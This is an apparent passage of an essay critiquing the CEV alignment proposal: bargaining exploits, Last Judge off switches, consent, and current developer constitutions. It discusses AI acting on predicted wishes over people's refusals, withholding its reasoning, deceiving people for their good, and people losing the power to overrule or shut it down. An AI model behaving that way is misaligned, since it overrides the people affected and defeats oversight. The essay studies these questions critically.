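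Arbital proposed borrowing a rule that Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Every person would have a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates would bargain as if the final vote would be settled by a lottery in which a group with 1% of the votes had a 1% chance of getting its way. The imaginary lottery gives minorities something to bargain with, so that a narrow majority can't do whatever it likes to everyone else.

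But Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the rule gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky restates the problem with simple numbers in a note on the Arbital page. Suppose that 1% of people are spoilers who would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while a future chosen by anybody in the other 99% would be worth +1. If the delegates reach no deal, the lottery is worth this much to an ordinary person:

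0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

A future worth nothing is slightly better than that, so the other 99% would agree to give the spoilers everything in exchange for being left unharmed.

In his own version, Cederborg imagines fanatics who want to punish everyone else as heretics, and a superintelligence that can devise far worse punishments than humans can. If the worst punishment were worth −1,000,000 to a heretic, the lottery would be worth about −9,999, so each heretic would do better to accept a certain punishment worth −9,000. The fanatics would agree if they preferred a certain punishment to a small chance of the worst one. The parliament would then vote overwhelmingly for mass torture, even though almost nobody wanted it.

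Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The Arbital entry dated from 2016, according to Cederborg, and a team that followed it before 2023 might have unintentionally handed the future to a few fanatics because of what looked like a technical detail.

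Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, but the programmers must still define "well-being", and a fanatic may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul. The remedy also protects only those whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so under the standard proposal it would not protect animals.

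The remedy is also, in effect, a right that others cannot vote away, and Yudkowsky refused to write such a right into the first version of CEV. He said in 2004 that a bill of rights from the programmers would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. *Position* (2026) goes further than Cederborg and proposes a "floor" of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI with this floor would not deceive people for their own good, even if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve.

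Cederborg's argument seems stronger. If the programmers leave Steve unprotected, they are also choosing what may happen to him, and he has more reason to object to that choice than to being protected. Yudkowsky is right that they might word the protection badly, but they might also get the rest of the procedure wrong.

### Can CEV undo its designers' choices?

Yudkowsky's main answer to worries about the starting design is that CEV can replace it. The AI might examine many possible starting procedures, work out the result of each, and find that one stands out as best. If every reasonable starting procedure led to the same result, the programmers' choice among them would hardly matter.

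But some starting rules can block their own replacement. Suppose that 60% of extrapolated humanity wants the AI to act whenever at least 60% of people agree. If the programmers begin with a threshold of 50%, the proposal passes and the threshold becomes 60%. If they begin with 90%, the proposal fails and the threshold stays at 90%. The same wishes lead to different rules, even though the AI follows its instructions correctly in both cases.

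The programmers can reduce this problem by choosing rules that humanity could easily change. Yudkowsky uses this argument to favor a collective procedure over one that gives each person their own wish, and it would also count against a 90% threshold. But rules that are easy to change may also be easy to change for the worse. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of people are selfish at heart and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He still declines to block that outcome in advance, because programmers who adjust CEV until it gives the answer they want might as well abandon it.

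### Three tries and 1.6 bits

Yudkowsky also limits how often the programmers may start again if a design fails. He suggests about three attempts in all, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among three contains log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, and a choice among sixteen contains four. He says programmers who flipped through workable designs to find one that suited them especially well would be gerrymandering. Arbital adds a practical reason for stopping early. After a dozen failures, the design that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

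The figure is roughly right for programmers who look at the results of three designs and choose one, although the option of rejecting all three would bring it to two bits. But it doesn't count the programmers' earlier choice of which three designs to run. Picking one design out of a million takes about 20 bits, and the programmers do that before they run anything. Yudkowsky's own suggestions for later attempts include an idealised generic human, the same human with a push toward altruism, and an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Programmers who put the last two on the list would already have decided a good deal about the future.

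Not all of those 20 bits would give the programmers control, however. If they had no idea where any of the million designs led, choosing among them would be like rolling a die. They probably can't predict how extrapolating people by sixty years instead of fifty would change the outcome. They can predict much more easily what would happen if they left out animals or let a bare majority hurt everyone else. These predictable choices give them control, and limiting the number of attempts doesn't reduce it. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much is at stake, since the choice between extrapolating everyone and extrapolating only men is just one bit.

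Arbital suggests a further check in case most of humanity would choose something monstrous, such as legal ownership of artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate the volition of everyone who had contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let the combined result approve or reject the CEV of all humanity. After a rejection, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down. This arrangement has three possible outcomes, so by Yudkowsky's measure it also gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits. But nobody outside the project would have this veto, and the project's designers would write the rule for whose wishes to discard after the first rejection.

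## Can a predicted will stand in for people's actual consent?

Yudkowsky's strict rule for helping a friend is not to act on a guess about what the friend would want beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict one another badly and evolution has given them a strong urge to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows some exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

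CEV deliberately lets a predicted will stand in for people's actual consent. The AI could act on wishes that people would recognise as their own only after years of education and argument, and billions of people who never authorised it would live with the results. Yudkowsky's reason for holding an AI to a different standard than a person is that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is deadly, Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back, and the genie obeys and kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. An AI powerful enough to grant any wish therefore can't assume that obedience is safe. It might also predict Fred much better than his friends do, and it need not share their urge to run his life.

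This answer is incomplete because Fred's refusal matters as more than evidence of what is good for him. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who says no, even if the surgeon is certain that the operation would help and that the patient would later be grateful. The patient has the right to decide, and better predictions don't transfer that right to the surgeon. Doctors do rely on predicted consent when a patient is unconscious, because nobody can ask, the treatment can't wait, and the patient can refuse further treatment after waking up. Yudkowsky's hope that humanity would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI fits this case fairly well, but a permanent arrangement would not.

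### Ruling people in the name of their real selves

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described a similar danger from states and political movements. Some thinkers divide a person into an everyday self, full of passing desires, and a "real" self that is rational and wants what is truly good. A ruler who claims to know what people's real selves want can ignore what they say, and even torture them, on behalf of those real selves. Berlin accepted that force might sometimes benefit the person who suffers it, but he objected to the claim that it stops being force because the person's real self has agreed to it.

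A dictator can invent the wishes of people's real selves, whereas CEV would have to derive its answers from facts about their minds. Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that Berlin found most sinister. He says a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if he disagreed with it. But he could not stop it by disagreeing. He also guesses that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might then consult their volitions instead of working out their own philosophies. He wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". His worry is reasonable, but people can't effectively contest a decision when they can't see the reasons for it.

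Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them act on their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. A smoker who asks an AI to stop ordering cigarettes has authorised it to refuse later requests. Under CEV, the AI would act without being asked, because it infers that the smoker would have asked.

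### The libertarian's objection

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answers in the essay, worried that CEV might let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He argued that an AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, so if most of extrapolated humanity does not, the majority might win. When he asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, Rovner answered that it should have power only over the minority themselves.

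Rovner concluded that he was probably a pure libertarian and said that libertarianism is about not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky refused to include a bill of rights for the same reason, arguing that "either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do."

That reply treats two different impositions as equal. A rule against coercing Rovner stops other people from coercing him, while a rule that lets the majority coerce him takes away his power over his own life. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, saying that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, and that he does so only because he isn't sure. He used to think an AI should prevent even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but came to believe that this would destroy much of human nature.

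Giving people power "over themselves" is also harder than Rovner's answer suggests. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that grants every individual their own extrapolated wish, including six-month-old babies. The expectation that a baby will become an adult comes from its genes and its parents, not from its own mind, so the AI might turn it into a kind of super-infant while its parents wept. Yudkowsky expects that 95% of people would want to prevent this, and asks whether anyone is sure they don't want a tyranny of that majority. Under an individual procedure, the programmers would have to decide permanently what counts as an individual and when a child can choose for itself.

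This is why he calls the individual procedure a one-way hatch. Humanity could vote to move from a collective procedure into separate domains, but it could not move back. He says he would recommend the individual procedure if the hatch opened the other way.

The argument works well against programmers' mistakes, but it gives a minority little reassurance. A majority that benefits from coercion has no reason to vote for separate domains. If 80% of people vote to exclude the other 20%, the 20% will have no later vote to reverse their exclusion. The individual procedure is also less of a trap than he suggests. People could pool their domains by agreement, even if they couldn't change the background rules, leaving out only those who refused to join. Humanity as a whole could reverse the collective procedure, but Rovner was worried about people who might have no say in that decision.

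### Whether to look before launch

Yudkowsky also reassured Rovner that before CEV could begin, a Last Judge would have to approve the outcome. This person would look at what CEV is predicted to do and could only approve or stop it. Yudkowsky wasn't certain that a Last Judge would be necessary, and expected a better theory of AI to settle the matter.

Checking the future a CEV predicts lets its builders catch errors, but it also tempts them to overrule everyone who comes after them. Arbital illustrates this with ancient Greeks who are wise enough to build a CEV instead of programming an AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle. If they look at the predicted future, they will see no glorious deaths in battle and may cancel it in horror. If they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a design mistake, and the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

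Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks something about humanity's distant future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because things will get better. A horrified Last Judge would therefore have to work out whether the extrapolation had failed or people had improved.

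To limit the temptation to meddle, the Last Judge would send back a single bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. Arbital suggests putting this volunteer in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, so that the programmers learn nothing about what was wrong. Looking at the predicted future might also be dangerous, since it could contain things that hijack the mind of anyone who sees them. Yudkowsky would advise his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to surround a Last Judge with safeguards, because he wouldn't want them to find out that everyone ends up an atheist and start making adjustments.

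Even a perfect Last Judge would not supply humanity's consent, because one person chosen by the programmers would be saying yes for about eight billion others. The judge is meant to prevent a disaster, and Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* that nobody should rely on a judge even for that. He mainly considers a version in which the AI also extrapolates the judge, so that a wiser form of that person holds the off switch.

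If the designers start from a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, the extrapolation would begin with something that resembles Steve but isn't Steve. The resulting mind might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still approve the launch, because it felt that a non-human had no right to veto a human project. The real Steve would not notice the problem. The AI would have no reason to object, because the mistaken definitions are part of its goal.

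The designers could require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced him. But this requirement favours minds like Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces Dave. If every reasonable version of Steve would reject a procedure that favours Daves, the requirement would rule out all the reasonable versions and might leave Dave to speak for Steve. Cederborg points out that asking an idealised Steve whether this is acceptable would be circular, because somebody must first choose how to idealise him.

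These examples are contrived, but the circularity is a serious problem for any extrapolated judge. The living judge of 2004 avoids it, but Cederborg doubts that any ordinary human understands extrapolation well enough for their approval to mean much. He adds that the check could fail in a more mundane way. If the judge kept saying no, a sensible team might decide that the switch was faulty and disable it to launch before a dangerous rival. He doesn't oppose having a judge, which he compares to a seatbelt that is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

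### A veto for the people who built it

The "selfish bastards" problem is that CEV might work correctly and still produce something terrible. In Yudkowsky's example, a selfish 80% of humanity might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings, because the voters themselves would lose nothing. A Last Judge could refuse to launch such a CEV.

The three-stage plan on Arbital would instead let the contributors' extrapolated volition veto everyone's CEV. The AI would then try a fallback that leaves out people's disregard for others, and if the contributors' volition vetoed that too, the AI would shut down. At each vote, the contributors' volition may judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, without comparing it to what might come next. The AI would also remove any worry about a veto from everyone else's extrapolation, so that the threat of one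 does not change what they choose.

Giving contributors a veto seems to break Yudkowsky's rule that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Suppose a project has 1,000 equal contributors and the world has eight billion people. Each contributor has one eight-billionth of the first decision, like everybody else, but also one thousandth of the veto, a share eight million times as large. Since the plan weights contributors by how much they contributed, one rich funder might control most of the veto.

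The best defence of the contributors' veto is that it is a refusal to take part. Arbital argues that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built, because "our own power may not be used against us." That justifies a veto that ends in a shutdown, which is another off switch. The fallback is harder to justify this way, because there the contributors' objection changes the AI that everyone else will have to live with.

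Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. People who think it is fine to act unilaterally can't complain if the contributors unilaterally leave out that part of them. This is a good answer to would-be slave owners, but someone who would never enslave anybody could still ask why a group of engineers and donors should decide what is too horrible, instead of a jury drawn from the whole world. The contributors' best reply is that the artificial people have more at stake than anyone and no vote. That is a strong reason for somebody to have a veto, but it doesn't show that the contributors should be the ones to hold it.

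### Asking people directly

Ordinary governments have a practical reason to seek people's actual consent. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that an arrangement can coordinate people only while they keep accepting it. If leaders bypass public participation, people resist, find ways around the rules or withdraw. But nobody could withdraw from a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. There would still be a moral reason to ask for people's consent, but they would have no way to make the superintelligence ask.

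Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether the people an AI affects should choose its values, or whether experts should. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.) Nobody knows for certain which values are correct, so nobody can justify forcing values on others by proving that they are right. Supporters of democracy hope that giving everyone a say will justify the result instead. To show that this prevents illegitimate coercion, they would have to establish that:

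1. an AI's values can really coerce people;
2. the coercion would be unjustified;
3. a democratic procedure could justify it;
4. leaving the choice to experts could not prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces nobody if its users can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop themselves, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. They suggest that experts could prevent coercion by making sure people can always choose among several AIs with different values. Steingrüber and Baum do not discuss CEV, but an AI that controlled the world's future would leave people with no alternative. It could then easily meet the condition for coercion, and experts could not prevent this by offering people other AIs.

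The third condition is harder to meet because every democratic procedure needs rules, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and favour combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

CEV's defenders can fairly point out that democracy can't get everyone's consent to its own starting rules either. But voters can see a proposal, argue against it and try to reverse it later, while someone whom CEV misunderstood might be unable to do any of these things. The drawback of real participation is that people vote with the knowledge and prejudices they have now. *Position* notes that majorities have often supported discriminatory rules, and argues that a legitimate process can still produce bad ones.

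*Position* instead proposes a minimum set of fixed constraints that no extrapolated wish may override. For example, an AI that doctors judged only by its results might discover that patients stick to a treatment better when it exaggerates the benefits, but the constraints would still forbid it from lying. Nobody voted for these constraints, and *Position* concedes that they come from a particular tradition. It defends them by arguing that almost any goal depends on them. Honesty is also justified because people can't meaningfully consent to something an AI has lied to them about.

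### What AI developers do now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI implements CEV. Both companies write down how they want their models to behave, train the models accordingly, and keep the power to retrain them.

Anthropic published its current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to the company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, and should be honest, act ethically and follow the company's guidelines. Anthropic admits in the constitution that some of the thinking behind it may turn out to be "deeply wrong in retrospect", and intends to revise it. The company is therefore choosing the values itself, which Yudkowsky warned against. But it can still correct its mistakes, whereas CEV's programmers would give up that power at launch.

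Several critics ask what entitles Anthropic to make the choice. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says the document "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy" because it consists of private norms and is not a social contract. A member of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, calls for the kind of protection Yudkowsky refused to write into CEV in the Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Mowshowitz makes a more modest suggestion in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He wants Anthropic to promise to consult its employee Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say so publicly if it overrules either of them. That would be a useful check, but it wouldn't give the public a say.

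The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is a real attempt by developers to limit their own power. But the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the constitution does not fully cover some specialised models, and argues that these include the ones the US military uses.

OpenAI has asked for public input more directly. In 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people in various countries on how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants, and then changed parts of it. The participants gave their actual views, but OpenAI decided which ones to adopt.

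In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority, according to an Axios report (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and argue that once AI demonstrably makes better decisions, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea the same day, saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on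 Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. CEV would follow that preference only if it survived extrapolation. But his distinction between governing and doing a task leaves difficult cases in between, such as an AI that distributes economic resources, which Mills notes Amodei described as one possible future in a 2024 essay. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writings still point towards a handover to AI, as do more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

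Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that even a benevolent AI ruler would leave little room for human self-determination. She quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects such a ruler and does not want one, but thinks it much better than everyone dying. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in 2004, writing that he would prefer an external god to death. He thought CEV was better than either, because an AI that worked from humanity's own wishes would not be external. Someone who shares Teslo's objection could reply that people would still be unable to overrule the AI.

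In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, so that people can stay in control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan for this. He thinks every alternative to a handover would be worse, except not building superintelligence at all.
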